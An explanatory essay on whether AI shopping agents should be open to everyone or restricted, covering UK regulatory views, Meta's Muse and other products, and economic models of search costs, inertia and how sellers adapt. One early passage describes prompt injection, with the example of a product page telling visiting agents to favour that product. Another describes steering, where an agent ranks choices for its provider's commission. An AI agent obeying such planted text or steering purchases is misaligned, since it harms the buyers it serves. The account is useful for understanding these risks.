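# Should AI Agents That Buy for Consumers Be Open to Everyone or Restricted?

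## What a buying agent does, and what "democratise" and "restrict" can mean

AI shopping agents are software that looks for products on a person's behalf and, in more capable versions, also places the order and pays. They grew out of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which at first could only answer questions about what to buy. In 2025 and 2026 several large companies added the ability to complete a purchase, and in September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, released an agent with a free tier in the United States. People who want such agents to be available to everyone expect them to find better deals for buyers who lack the time to shop around, while those who want limits expect more fraud, more unsuitable purchases and easier manipulation of markets.

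The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *AI shopping agents*, a guide to UK consumer law by the law firm CMS. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), observed that firms now apply the label "agentic" to older rules-based software with little real autonomy. The feature that matters for deciding who should have access is the ability to commit someone to a deal. A *transacting agent* is an AI system that can complete a purchase, booking, switch or payment for a person, not only recommend one. That person is the agent's *principal*. The *mandate* is the authority the principal gives the agent, including the task, its limits and how the principal can withdraw that authority.

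### One purchase, from instruction to return

CMS gives the example of a buyer who asks an agent for a blue men's T-shirt in size XL, from any store, for between £30 and £40, delivered to the buyer's home and charged to an American Express card. This mandate caps the price but sets few other limits. It doesn't specify the fabric, the delivery date or the seller's reputation, so the agent has to decide these itself.

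The agent then searches for offers. *Search cost* is the time, effort and money a buyer spends finding and comparing one more offer, and it is the cost that agents most obviously reduce. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, lists in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) tasks that software could take over at this stage: turning a request in ordinary language into a structured comparison, combining results from many retailers, and working out total prices with fees included. Searching also means reading pages that strangers wrote, which exposes the agent to *prompt injection*. This happens when the agent wrongly treats text on a page as an instruction, such as a line on a product page telling any visiting agent to prefer that product.

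Next, the agent selects one shirt. If its provider earns a commission from one of the shops and the ranking favours that shop, this is *steering*, which means directing a choice towards what profits the provider or its partners. A *mis-sale* occurs when error, bias, misleading information or a conflict of interest leads to the sale of something unsuitable for the buyer. The damage is small for a T-shirt but may be large for an insurance policy that excludes the buyer's existing illness.

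A system that stops before the fourth stage, the contract, is a recommender, even if it has filled the basket and typed in the address. CMS draws the same line between agents that "assist" and agents that "execute". Placing the order obliges the buyer to pay, so UK regulations from 2013 require an online seller to show the main characteristics and the total price directly beforehand. They also require the buyer to acknowledge the duty to pay, for instance by pressing a button marked "Buy now". A transacting agent presses that button for the buyer.

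The agent can bring back a particular shirt and wait for approval, or it can buy whatever fits the original instruction. CMS considers the second case the uncertain one, because the UK rules assume that a human reviews and places the order. The firm also points out that people already give a credit card to an assistant or a relative with roughly this much guidance, so the situation is not wholly new.

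The next step is payment, where payment companies have put a limited credential between the agent and the buyer's bank card. Stripe, which processes online payments, opened its consumer wallet, Link, to agents in spring 2026. Shopifreaks' *Stripe introduces Link, a consumer digital wallet* describes the steps. The owner connects the agent to the wallet. When the agent has an order ready, it creates a spend request, which the owner reviews and approves from a notification. The agent then receives a one-time card or a payment token in place of the real card details. For Meta's agent, Stripe says that more than a million businesses accept the payment method a customer has saved in Link, and that elsewhere the wallet issues a virtual card that works once, for the approved purchase only. Together, the request and approval record the mandate for that purchase. This record matters in a dispute because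 the law separates an *unauthorised payment*, to which the account holder did not consent, from one that the holder approved by mistake or after a trick. A one-time card limits what a thief can take, but it does not ensure that the order is right. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of an order for the wrong shoe size at the correct price, where the total looks plausible.

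The last stage is the return. CMS expects that consumers who get the wrong item can usually send it back for a refund, and Link adds free returns on eligible purchases. A non-refundable flight or a pension transfer is harder to undo than the purchase of a shirt.

### Levels of autonomy

UK regulators have two easily confused scales for how much an AI system does without a human. The DRCF's scale, from March 2026, names the AI's role, while the scale in the Mills Review, from July, names the human's. Both documents cite the same 2025 paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

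| Level | DRCF: the AI is a... | Mills: the human is a(n)... | Mills's example from finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool, which does only what the user asks in the moment | Operator | Summarises product terms |
| 2 | Assistant, which plans a few steps and proposes moves but leaves execution to the user | Collaborator | Compares savings products with the user's input |
| 3 | Operator, which runs a bounded task from start to finish once the user authorises it | Consultant | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences |
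| 4 | Collaborator, which starts and coordinates work without constant prompts but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Approver | Prepares an application or transfer for approval |
| 5 | Autonomous actor, which makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Observer | Executes approved actions and logs them for review |

So an "operator" is a fairly capable machine in the DRCF's paper and a person with a simple tool in Mills's. The rows also match only roughly. An agent at the DRCF's level 3 can already submit an expense claim, while the AI at Mills's level 3 is still drafting a plan and asking questions. An agent that can transact therefore first appears at level 3 on the DRCF's scale and level 4 on Mills's.

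In March the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and described the collaborator as still mostly theoretical. That month the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) similarly reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that early shopping agents could search, compare and start simple actions, with the user's confirmation. Six months later Meta described a mass-market product that makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks permission before it buys. That fits the DRCF's definition of a collaborator quite closely and makes the user an approver in Mills's terms.

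The move from approver to observer matters most for shopping, since an observer may first see the shirt when the parcel arrives. Stripe has said that it will eventually let Link users set spending limits or allow agents to act without approval. CMS reports that giving an agent a prepaid debit card is already becoming widespread among users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run for themselves. Mills expects retail finance to adopt a tiered approach, with more automation for routine, easily reversed actions and stronger controls for large sums or important outcomes. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a law firm's summary, says that a regulator may struggle to identify a responsible person at the approver and observer stages, the top of the scale.

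An agent need not operate at the same level for every task. Meta's agent lets a user give it permission to read email but not to send any, and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

### What consumers can use in December 2026

Meta's agent, Muse, is the most widely available of these products. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. He also said that Muse carries no advertising but the company is exploring "commerce opportunities" as a source of revenue, which is relevant to the question of steering. Two weeks after the launch, the app topped Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's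 Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). By 9 November it had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada, according to Ingham (2026) in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*.

Meta then launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, after revising its terms of use in talks with the CMA (Radar Digital, *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA*, 2026). *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) called it the first AI agent product that a Big Tech company had launched in the country. According to CMS, some agents could complete purchases there in the summer of 2025, until new guardrails stopped them. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European Union launch on 7 December.

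Muse works in a browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a second system, Sentinel, which runs apart from the agent and checks everything the agent tries to send to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or pass it to the user. Muse can use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them, and it keeps a full log of what it has done and plans to do. In Britain, users must be 18 or over and must approve each purchase, even at a shop where they have connected an account and saved a card. Meta names Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet among its British partners. GeekRadar cautions that only some of these companies let customers link an account so that Muse can find a booking or reorder an item, and that at the others Muse just navigates the website.

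ChatGPT has moved in the other direction. OpenAI had introduced Instant Checkout, which completed the sale inside the chat and took a small fee. *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (Axios, 2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was three times lower when shoppers checked out inside ChatGPT than when they were sent to Walmart's own site. By March 2026, OpenAI had pulled back to helping people discover products. Shoppers who find a Shopify merchant's product in ChatGPT now pay in the merchant's own online store, through a browser inside the app or a separate tab, Retail Insight Network reported, so ChatGPT is again only a recommender for these purchases. Walmart signalled that it too was phasing out the original approach.

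Google continued to add checkout to its products. *Stripe partners with Google to bring agentic checkout to Gemini* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Stripe enabled purchases within the Gemini app and Google's AI search in May 2026. The systems are not yet fully integrated. According to GeekRadar, Google's search could read a user's Wallet in late November, but paying still took a separate step.

Amazon's "Buy for Me" lets customers order from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon. When CMS described it, around spring 2026, only US customers could use it or buy things inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Amazon did not let shoppers buy its items inside those two chatbots.

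### Four questions under two words

*Democratising* agents means making capable ones widely available and usable across shops and services, through low prices, public provision or a legal right of access. *Restricting* them means limiting who may offer or use them, where they may operate or what they may do. A statute, a regulator's rules or a platform's terms can impose these limits. Each word covers several positions, because agents can be open or restricted in four respects.

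Access to an agent depends partly on price and partly on permission. A free tier widens access, while an age limit or a licensing requirement for providers narrows it. The question also concerns the *unassisted consumer*, a buyer who has no agent in a market where others do, and whom sellers may come to treat differently. Mills worries about unequal access to good AI services and recommends a public-interest AI service to build people's financial capability.

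For now, sites largely decide whether agents may use them. Axios reported that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Amazon's position reflects its interests, since it sends its own agent to other shops while keeping its goods out of rival chatbots. A *right of delegation* would take the decision away from platforms by giving people a legal right to have an agent of their choice act on a platform on the same terms as they do.

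The two autonomy scales cover what an agent may do unsupervised. Requiring more approvals does not automatically make an agent safer. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must confirm every small action start to confirm by reflex, so the company asks for confirmation only for the more sensitive actions.

Responsibility for a bad purchase is another separate issue. It could fall on the principal, the agent's provider, the shop or the payment company. One proposal is a *duty of loyalty*, a legal duty to act in the principal's interest and not to profit at the principal's expense. These rules do not directly exclude anyone, but they affect access because a provider that must cover every mistake may raise its price or withdraw the free version.

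A person can favour openness on one of these questions and restriction on another. For example, any adult can have the British version of Muse for free, but it needs separate approval for each purchase. Someone who supports both features favours openness about who can have an agent and restriction on what it can do alone.

A legislator might want every large shop to admit its customers' agents, but only agents from licensed providers that accept a duty of loyalty. This would give agents broad access to shops while restricting who may offer them and who is responsible for them. Opponents could object to one part and accept the other. For example, evidence that agents often choose unsuitable insurance would be a reason to require approval before they buy a policy, but not, without further argument, a reason for Resy to turn them away.

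## The case for wide access: cheaper search and less inertia

The main economic argument for wide access starts from the effort of shopping around. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Finding and comparing offers takes time, effort and sometimes money.
2. Many people therefore overpay, or stay with a provider that is no longer good value.
3. Agents make comparison much cheaper.
4. Agents also act on what they find, by buying, booking or switching.
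5. So people with agents end up better off, and those with the least time or confidence gain the most.

The CMA set out much of this case in *Agentic AI and consumers*. It listed switching providers, understanding tariffs, managing subscriptions and resolving complaints among the tasks that take time and concentration, and judged that these burdens fall hardest on households with less time, confidence or capacity. An agent could watch the market all year, so getting a better deal would no longer depend on someone remembering to look. The CMA described all these benefits as potential.

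### What a cheaper quote is worth

A standard model of search shows how a lower cost per quote reduces the buyer's bill. Suppose many shops sell the same product at prices spread evenly from £100 to £200. The buyer knows this range but not which shop charges what. Each quote takes money or time worth c to the buyer, who can stop at any point and accept the latest offer.

If the buyer has an offer at price r, another quote beats it only if it falls between £100 and r, and the chance of that is (r − 100)/100. Quotes in that range average halfway between £100 and r, so they save (r − 100)/2 on average. Multiplying the chance by the average saving gives the expected benefit of one more quote, (r − 100)²/200. It makes sense to keep looking while this benefit is larger than c, so the buyer's stopping price is the r at which (r − 100)²/200 = c.

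A person who searches by hand might spend £8 worth of time on each quote. Then (r − 100)² is 1,600, so r is £140 and the buyer takes the first price below that. Prices below £140 are spread evenly between £100 and £140, so the average price paid is £120. Four quotes in ten are below £140, so the buyer needs 2.5 quotes on average, which take £20 worth of time.

Now suppose an agent lowers the cost of a quote to £0.50. The stopping price drops to £110. One quote in ten is that low, so on average the search takes ten quotes and costs £5. The average price paid is £105. Including the search, the purchase costs £110 instead of £140, and half of the £30 gain comes from the lower price.

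The same formula covers people who find searching harder or easier than this buyer does.

| Cost per quote | Stopping price | Average number of quotes | Average price paid | Search cost | Total | Gain from an agent at £0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £32 | £180 | 1.25 | £140 | £40 | £180 | £70 |
| £8 | £140 | 2.5 | £120 | £20 | £140 | £30 |
| £2 | £120 | 5 | £110 | £10 | £120 | £10 |
| £0.50 | £110 | 10 | £105 | £5 | £110 | – |

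In this example, the people who find searching hardest gain the most, as long as they use the agent and it works as well for them as for anyone else. But a $20 monthly subscription, like Muse's cheaper one, would use up a £30 gain in about two months.

The example holds sellers' prices fixed, but shops charging £180 would have to respond if most buyers refused to pay more than £110. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes cases in which AI shopping tools lead sellers to raise prices.

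It also assumes that every shop sells the same thing. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models purchases where the product has to fit the buyer, such as hiring a caterer. The buyer runs a series of pass-or-fail checks on each firm (the cuisine, the date, a guest's allergy) and pays for each check. Buyers arrive one after another and learn from earlier buyers' results. Each buyer scores a firm by the expected value of a good match, minus the price and the expected cost of the checks, and ignores firms whose score isn't positive. A few bad early results can therefore push a good caterer's score to zero or below, after which nobody checks it again and its record never recovers.

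Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper checks improve long-run learning in the market and leave consumers better off, if the set of possible checks stays the same. A lower cost raises every firm's score, so fewer good firms drop out of consideration.

Agents may also ask questions that buyers could not easily ask before, but whether this helps consumers depends on what the platform records. If it records only that a caterer failed, later buyers cannot tell whether the caterer was unavailable on the date or couldn't handle allergies. In some of the Lucier examples and simulations, more informative search under such records made consumers worse off, because buyers stopped considering useful firms too early. More informative search helped in a simpler version of the model, where one payment covers all the checks and the platform records each answer. The theory therefore supports cheaper search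 more firmly than it supports more informative search.

### How much people lose by staying put

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) gives three figures for gaps that AI might close in British retail finance. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, 30% hold life or income protection, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. These figures are defensible, but none measures inertia alone.

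Mills takes the advice figure from an FCA survey, which counts people who received advice within a single year. Many of the other 91% did not need any. The FCA's estimate of unmet need is much smaller, at 15.8 million adults (29%), up from 25% in 2017, according to Financial Planning Today's *16m people may not be getting the financial advice they need*. Even that estimate is based on wealth, such as having £10,000 or more to invest, rather than on whether people wanted advice.

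The share of adults with protection insurance depends on which policies count. In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 28% of adults held life insurance and 6% held income protection, so between 28% and 34% held at least one. Mills's 30% fits that range, though the page Mills cites for it is about contents insurance. If private medical insurance, critical illness cover and similar policies also count, the share rises to 46%.

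People also go without protection for reasons that an agent may not change. In a survey of 14,326 people in autumn 2025, 58% had no protection policy (Montrose, 2025, *FCA consumer research*). Of those without one, 19% said it was too expensive, 18% had other financial priorities, 17% did not think they needed it, 10% had not got round to it and 9% did not know where to start. Only the last two answers clearly describe inertia or search cost. A better quote might help some of those who found cover too expensive, but it would do little for someone who has no dependants and doesn't want life insurance.

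The savings figure changes with the interest rate that counts as low:

- ClearScore's *How much UK cash earns no interest?* cites Bank of England data showing £283.2 billion earning nothing in July 2026. Most of this is in current accounts, and some of it is money for bills.
- Professional Paraplanner's *UK adult savings balances earning 1.5% interest or less exceeds £300 billion* (2026) gives £338 billion for savings accounts at or below that rate.
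- MoneyAge's *Savings balances earning 1% or less surge in 2025* gives nearly £70 billion for the lower cut-off in its title.

The £338 billion is probably the best guide to how much money a savings agent could move, since it leaves out current accounts. ClearScore's *Choice of savings accounts reaches a record high, according to Moneyfacts* lists the five best easy-access rates in September 2026 as 4.30% to 5.00%, against an average of 2.53%. Moving £338 billion from 1.5% to 4.3% would earn savers about £9.5 billion more a year, if banks kept paying that rate to everyone who asked for it. The average account in this group holds £6,593, so its owner would gain about £185 a year. Several of the top rates include a bonus that ends after six to 12 months, so a saver has to move again to keep the gain. Software should be better than most people at making these repeat moves on time.

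These gains would go mainly to people who already have money. Accounts with more than £10,000 hold £284 billion of the £338 billion. A saver with £1,000 would gain £28 a year from the same move, or £43 if the money had earned nothing before. According to the FCA's *More people have bank accounts but one in ten have no cash*, one adult in ten has no cash savings and another 21% have less than £1,000. So even a perfect savings agent would be worth less than £1 a week to nearly a third of adults. The claim that the worst-off gain most is more plausible for bills, which everyone has to pay, than for savings.

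Regulators can also tackle inertia without agents. In July 2023 the FCA published a 14-point plan to make banks and building societies pass on rises in interest rates, communicate better with savers and offer them better deals. It then worked with the nine largest firms on fair value for easy-access customers. The following year, the FCA (2024) expected further improvements in some areas.

### Why insurance, energy and savings may gain more than ordinary shopping

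Unlike one-off purchases, insurance, energy and savings contracts usually continue until the customer acts, so a customer who does nothing can lose money every year. The FCA's *Cash savings market study final findings*, from an earlier period, reported that about a third of the money in easy-access accounts was in accounts more than five years old, which paid less than newer ones.

Quotes also take more effort to get in these markets. Anyone can see the price of a shirt on a search page, but the price of car insurance depends on the driver, the address, the car and past claims, so the buyer has to fill in another form for each new insurer. In terms of the search example, searching may already cost a shirt buyer about £2 a quote, while it costs an insurance buyer closer to £8. An agent that keeps the customer's details on file can bring both down to the same low figure.

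Energy and savings offers are also easy to compare. Electricity works the same whichever supplier sells it, and savings accounts differ mainly in their rate, their bonus and how quickly the saver can withdraw. Insurance is harder to compare because two policies at different prices may exclude different things, so an agent that looks only for the lowest price could cause a mis-sale.

### What comparison sites delivered

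Price comparison websites already promised that people could enter their details once and see most of the market. They and other intermediaries, such as brokers, have changed how people buy insurance. According to Mills, insurers now sell only about 30% of home policies and 20% of motor policies directly.

People who switched through these routes saved money. Insurance Age's *FCA renewal transparency rules driving customer switching* reported average savings of £64 for drivers and £34 for householders who switched insurer after a year. These figures date from soon after April 2017, when a new rule required insurers to print last year's premium next to the renewal price.

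Many others did not switch. About two years after the rule took effect, the FCA estimated that around six million home and motor policyholders were not getting a good deal, Insurance Times reported. GoCompare, a comparison site that benefits when people switch, found that 4.1 million drivers had let their car insurance renew automatically. These figures show that millions of people can ignore a free comparison tool for years. They are not a guide to what a switcher would save today, because the FCA has since intervened in how insurers price these policies.

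Savings accounts provide more recent evidence. Anyone can easily look up the best rates in a free online table, yet savers still had £338 billion in accounts paying 1.5% or less in 2026. If the difficulty of finding a better rate were the only obstacle, much more of this money would have moved. Opening an account, proving one's identity and transferring the balance also take effort, and some people never look at the table.

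Supporters of agents can reply that a transacting agent does this work, which a comparison site leaves to the customer. If switching accounts takes an hour and a saver values that hour at £40, someone with £1,000 can reasonably pass up a gain of £28. If an agent reduces the work to a tap on a notification, the same gain becomes worth having. The saver also has to decide only once to use the agent, whereas a comparison site requires a new decision every year. Mills describes an agent that would monitor products continuously, compare the market at renewal and carry out routine switches within limits set by the customer.

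Such an agent must be able to complete the task, and in December 2026 it often can't. Mills reports that scattered permissions, limited data sharing between firms and payment systems designed for humans prevent agents from working across a person's accounts. The review expects mainstream agents to handle research, comparison and some payments, but is uncertain whether people will regularly delegate important financial decisions to them. Muse's British users must approve every purchase, so inertia can still prevent one if the user doesn't read the notification. Agents may also cover no more of the market than the older comparison sites did. For example, MoneySuperMarket now has an app inside ChatGPT, and a search that relies on it covers only the firms MoneySuperMarket covers.

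Some customers have good reasons to stay with their current provider. They may prefer a bank with a nearby branch, or an insurer that paid their last claim without a dispute. An agent that assumes every such customer should switch to save money will recommend switches that make people worse off.

### From possible savings to real ones

The most direct test of the argument would compare what people with agents pay with what similar people pay without them. Several early studies of AI shopping measure sales instead. Guo and colleagues cite research in which voice shopping assistants made it easier to gather information and increased consumers' spending, and other work in which AI-enhanced search led to more purchases. Lucier and colleagues cite field experiments in which retailers converted more visitors into buyers. These findings support the premise that AI makes search easier, but they do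 not show that anyone saved money. Higher spending could mean that people found things that suited them better, or that they bought things they would otherwise have gone without.

In April 2026, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for Mills. Of those who already used AI, 36% saw value in it helping them find better deals. This is evidence of demand, but the survey measured expectations and can't show whether people saved money. The £9.5 billion is likewise an estimate of what savers are missing, and none of it is money that agents have recovered.

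The survey found that 36% of adults would use an AI that makes financial recommendations, 30% would use one that acts with permission each time, and 20% would use one that acts alone within set goals. The least popular type offers the largest gains from continuous switching.

AI use was also low in the markets where shopping around is most common. In the previous year, 37% of adults had looked for, taken out or switched vehicle insurance, but only 8% of them had used AI to help, the same share as for home insurance. Among the 2% of adults who had sought debt advice, 45% had used AI. This may be because comparison sites already serve insurance buyers fairly well, while people in debt have fewer sources of help.

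The main difficulty with the claim that people with the least time or confidence would gain most is that they may not use agents. People who use AI for their finances tend to be younger, employed and on higher incomes. In the same survey, 45% of adults saw no benefit in using AI for day-to-day money management, and 24% said nothing would encourage them to use it. These respondents were generally older and had lower incomes. In the search example, a person who values the effort of getting each quote at £32 would gain £70 from an agent, but only if they used one.

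Price explains only part of this gap. Only 11% of AI users pay for a personal AI tool, so a free and capable agent would reach many more people than a subscription could. But the survey's respondents most often said they would be more willing to use AI if they had clear protection when something goes wrong (32%) or evidence that the system is accurate and reliable (30%). Some restrictions on agents could therefore increase use among these people. For example, a rule that guaranteed compensation for an agent's mistakes would limit what providers could offer, but might attract more of the cautious customers who stand to gain most.

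## Who keeps the gains once sellers adapt

The search example held shops' prices fixed, but real shops can respond to agents by changing their prices, adding fees or making cheap offers harder to claim. How much of the gains buyers with agents keep, and what happens to buyers without them, depend mainly on whether sellers can treat the two groups differently.

### Two sellers with one price for everyone

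Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980) explains why shops hold sales when some buyers know every price and others know none. The model also fits a market in which some buyers have agents. Suppose two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to produce, and every buyer will pay up to £100 for one. Agent users buy from the cheaper seller, and unassisted consumers pick a seller at random.

If nobody has an agent, both sellers charge £100, because a lower price would attract no extra customers. Once some buyers have agents, no fixed price lasts. If both sellers charged £90, either could drop to £89 and win all the agent users. The undercutting stops well above zero, because at some point a seller earns more by charging £100 and selling only to the buyers without agents who come in anyway. Each seller therefore varies its price unpredictably, which looks to shoppers like an occasional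 sale.

Suppose 20 of 100 buyers have agents. Each of the two sellers can count on 40 of the 80 unassisted buyers whatever it charges, so a price of £100 guarantees it £4,000. A seller that undercuts its rival also wins the 20 buyers with agents, for a total of 60. Below £66.67, those 60 buyers would bring in less than £4,000, so neither seller goes that low.

Every price between £66.67 and £100 must earn a seller the same £4,000 on average, or sellers would stop using the less profitable ones. A seller charging p expects to serve 40 + 20h buyers, where h is the chance that the rival charges more than p. Setting p(40 + 20h) equal to 4,000 gives h = 200/p − 2, which makes the average price 200 × ln(1.5), or about £81. The 80 unassisted buyers pay this price on average, for a total of £6,487. The two sellers take £8,000 between them, so the 20 agent users pay the other £1,513, or about £76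 each.

The same calculation for other levels of adoption gives these prices:

| Buyers with agents | Lowest price either seller charges | Average paid by the unassisted | Average paid by agent users | Average over all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100 | £100 | – | £100 |
| 20% | £67 | £81 | £76 | £80 |
| 50% | £33 | £55 | £45 | £50 |
| 80% | £11 | £27 | £18 | £20 |

Most of the benefit in this market comes from other people's agents. When 80% of buyers have an agent, a buyer without one pays £73 less than in a market with no agents, and only £9 more than an agent user. This is probably the best argument for wide access that also applies to people who will never use an agent.

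Sellers could not survive on £20 a sale if the product cost £30 to make. In Varian's own version, shops have fixed costs and new shops open until all of them only break even, so the number of shops is proportional to the number of uninformed buyers. Even then, uninformed buyers pay less on average when fewer buyers are uninformed.

Laboratory experiments give the model mixed support. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton confirmed its basic predictions in 2006, according to Garcia Gallego and colleagues. Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2020) found that prices rose significantly when sellers set them in turn instead of simultaneously. In a related experiment by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017), firms could also choose how to present their products. A larger share of price-conscious buyers did not lower prices when firms were well informed about their competitors' behaviour, because the firms could then keep prices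 high together. Online sellers can usually see each other's prices and respond quickly, so the figures in the table may be optimistic.

### Sellers who can tell the groups apart

Unassisted buyers benefit in this model only because each seller charges everyone the same price. If sellers could recognise an agent and quote it a separate price, they would compete for agent users until that price fell to cost, which is £0 here, and charge everyone else £100. This holds whether 20% or 80% of buyers have agents.

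With 80% adoption, sellers as a group take £2,000 from 100 buyers whether or not they set separate prices for buyers with and without agents. Under separate prices, each of the 20 unassisted buyers pays £73 more and each of the 80 agent users pays £18 less. Wide access therefore helps non-users only where sellers cannot identify them and charge them more.

Sellers may find it easy to recognise agents. A shop that lets customers link an account to Muse presumably knows which orders come through Muse. A seller can also separate agents from people without identifying either, by charging a fee that agents reliably avoid and people often forget to cancel.

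Suppose a car rental costs £80 to provide, and the company adds a £12 extra to the daily rate unless the customer cancels it online. If nobody cancels, competition pushes the daily rate down to £68, and everyone pays £80 in total. If half the customers have agents that cancel the extra, it brings in an average of only £6 per customer, so the daily rate must rise to £74. Customers with agents then pay £74, and those without pay £86. At 80% adoption, the rate is £77.60, and customers without agents pay £89.60. If everyone has an agent, everyone pays £80 again.

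With the fee, wider adoption makes the remaining non-users worse off, the opposite of the result in Varian's model. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, surveyed both kinds of market. A "search externality" arises when savvy buyers improve the deals available to everyone, and a "ripoff externality" arises when less savvy buyers fund generous deals. Whether an agent's savings come at other people's expense depends on which kind of market it enters.

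### A simulated car-rental market

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market built around a fee of this kind. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, played the renters, their assistants and six competing rental companies. Each of the 200 renters needed a car for a day of errands and appointments, and a renter who didn't get one paid $120 for taxis.

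The companies listed a daily rate of about $70, although each rental cost them $80, and made up the difference through two charges. One was a refuelling fee of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by refuelling the car themselves. The other was an add-on of up to $12 that came pre-ticked on the form. Renters could easily cancel the add-on online, but the deadline for doing so was buried in a twenty-clause agreement.

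Half the renters received an assistant. In some runs the assistant could only advise and set reminders, while in others it could also cancel the add-on after the renter approved its plan. A tenth of the renters never received one, and Huang and Xiao tracked their spending to measure the effect on bystanders. Companies could not see who had an assistant. They could change their rates and fees, move the fee disclosures, or make cancellation harder by adding confirmation steps or requiring a phone call.

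Each market ran for eight periods without assistants and then split into parallel versions with the same renters and random events. Some versions had assistants and others did not, and in some the companies had to keep their old terms. Comparing the versions separates the direct effect of assistants from the effect of the companies' response.

Huang and Xiao found that simulated renters acting on their own read at least one company's terms on 82.5% of days, but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. With an assistant that could act for them, timely cancellation rose to 97%. With an assistant that only gave advice, it rose to 93%, because the simulated renters usually followed a specific plan once they had approved it.

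Before running the simulation, Huang and Xiao also made a forecast using simple rules based on these measurements. The table compares that forecast with the average across 30 simulated markets where assistants could act, measured after the companies had adapted.

| Effect of introducing assistants | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per day for people with an assistant | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
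| Share of lost fee income that companies recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra daily spending by people who never had one | $3.60 | $0.40 |

Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when companies had to keep their old terms. That gain fell to $8.70 after the companies adapted, so users kept nearly two-thirds of it. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills, and the other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car. Sellers can easily take back a saving on fees, but they have little reason to stop an assistant from completing a booking.

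Non-users did much better than forecast because the companies cut their fees as well as raising their rates. When a company stopped charging for an add-on, it had to do so for everyone because it did not know who the non-users were.

The evidence that non-users lost almost nothing is weaker than the evidence that users saved money. The 95% interval for non-users' extra spending runs from a saving of about $0.60 to a cost of about $1.30 a day. In the first ten markets, non-users paid $1.71 more, with the lower end of the interval just above zero, while in the next twenty they saved a small amount. The paper includes results from these later markets but describes them in one passage as still running.

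The result also depends on how the companies behave. Across seven versions of the market, non-users tended to lose more where companies had relied more heavily on fees. The rule-based market produced the clear loss of $3.60, while a version that used a different language model in every role produced a clear saving of $4.70. The results from the five versions in between were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

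In another experiment, Huang and Xiao let the companies' automated pricing tool set the fees. The share of company-periods without a fee rose from 19% to 89%. Users' savings over the whole run fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day because fewer fees were left to avoid. Huang and Xiao found no sign that non-users lost.

Non-users may fare worse in a real market than the main result suggests. Huang and Xiao cite field research in which only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers opened a software licence, whereas the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days. Sellers gain more from hidden fees when customers don't read the terms. When simple programs that did not read replaced the simulated renters, companies obstructed cancellation at about half of the storefronts and non-users paid an estimated $5.60 more, though this estimate is imprecise. Obstruction can also eliminate the benefit to users. When a company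 accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with assistants cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals.

### Prices when everyone has AI help

If every buyer had an agent, prices would not necessarily fall. Guo and colleagues study this case with three sellers, whose products are of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform lists two of the products, and buyers without AI compare only those two. Buyers also give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs by a larger proportion between the products they see.

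The AI in this model can access all three products and has exact information about how much each buyer will pay for quality. It works either as an assistant, which shows the buyer the two best products, or as an agent, which selects the best one for the buyer to approve. Each seller knows which system buyers use and sets a single price.

An example shows how an accurate agent can raise prices. Three products have qualities of 100, 90 and 50, and buyers will pay between nothing and £2 for each unit of quality. The platform lists the two better products. Without AI, price stands out more than quality, so suppose buyers give quality only half its proper weight. The two products then seem more alike than they are, and their sellers compete hard on price. The model gives prices of £6.45 and £2.90.

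The agent weighs quality correctly, so the better product's advantage counts in full and its seller can charge more. Prices rise to £12.59 and £5.18, even though buyers can now also reach the third product. If buyers had already weighed quality correctly, prices without AI would have been £12.90 and £5.81, and the agent would have lowered both slightly. Prices therefore rise because the agent removes the buyers' bias, which had kept them down. When both prices rise in this way, consumers as a group are worse off.

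Other product ranges give different results. If the platform lists the high- and low-quality products, the agent always lowers the price of the low-quality one. Consumers then gain overall as long as the newly available middle product is good enough.

An assistant that leaves the final choice to the buyer can also raise prices. It may show wealthier buyers the best and mid-range products, and show less wealthy buyers the mid-range and cheapest ones. The mid-range seller charges everyone the same price, so a cut that wins over less wealthy buyers also reduces what it earns from wealthier ones. In some cases it gives up on the less wealthy buyers and charges more, which lets the seller of the best product charge more too.

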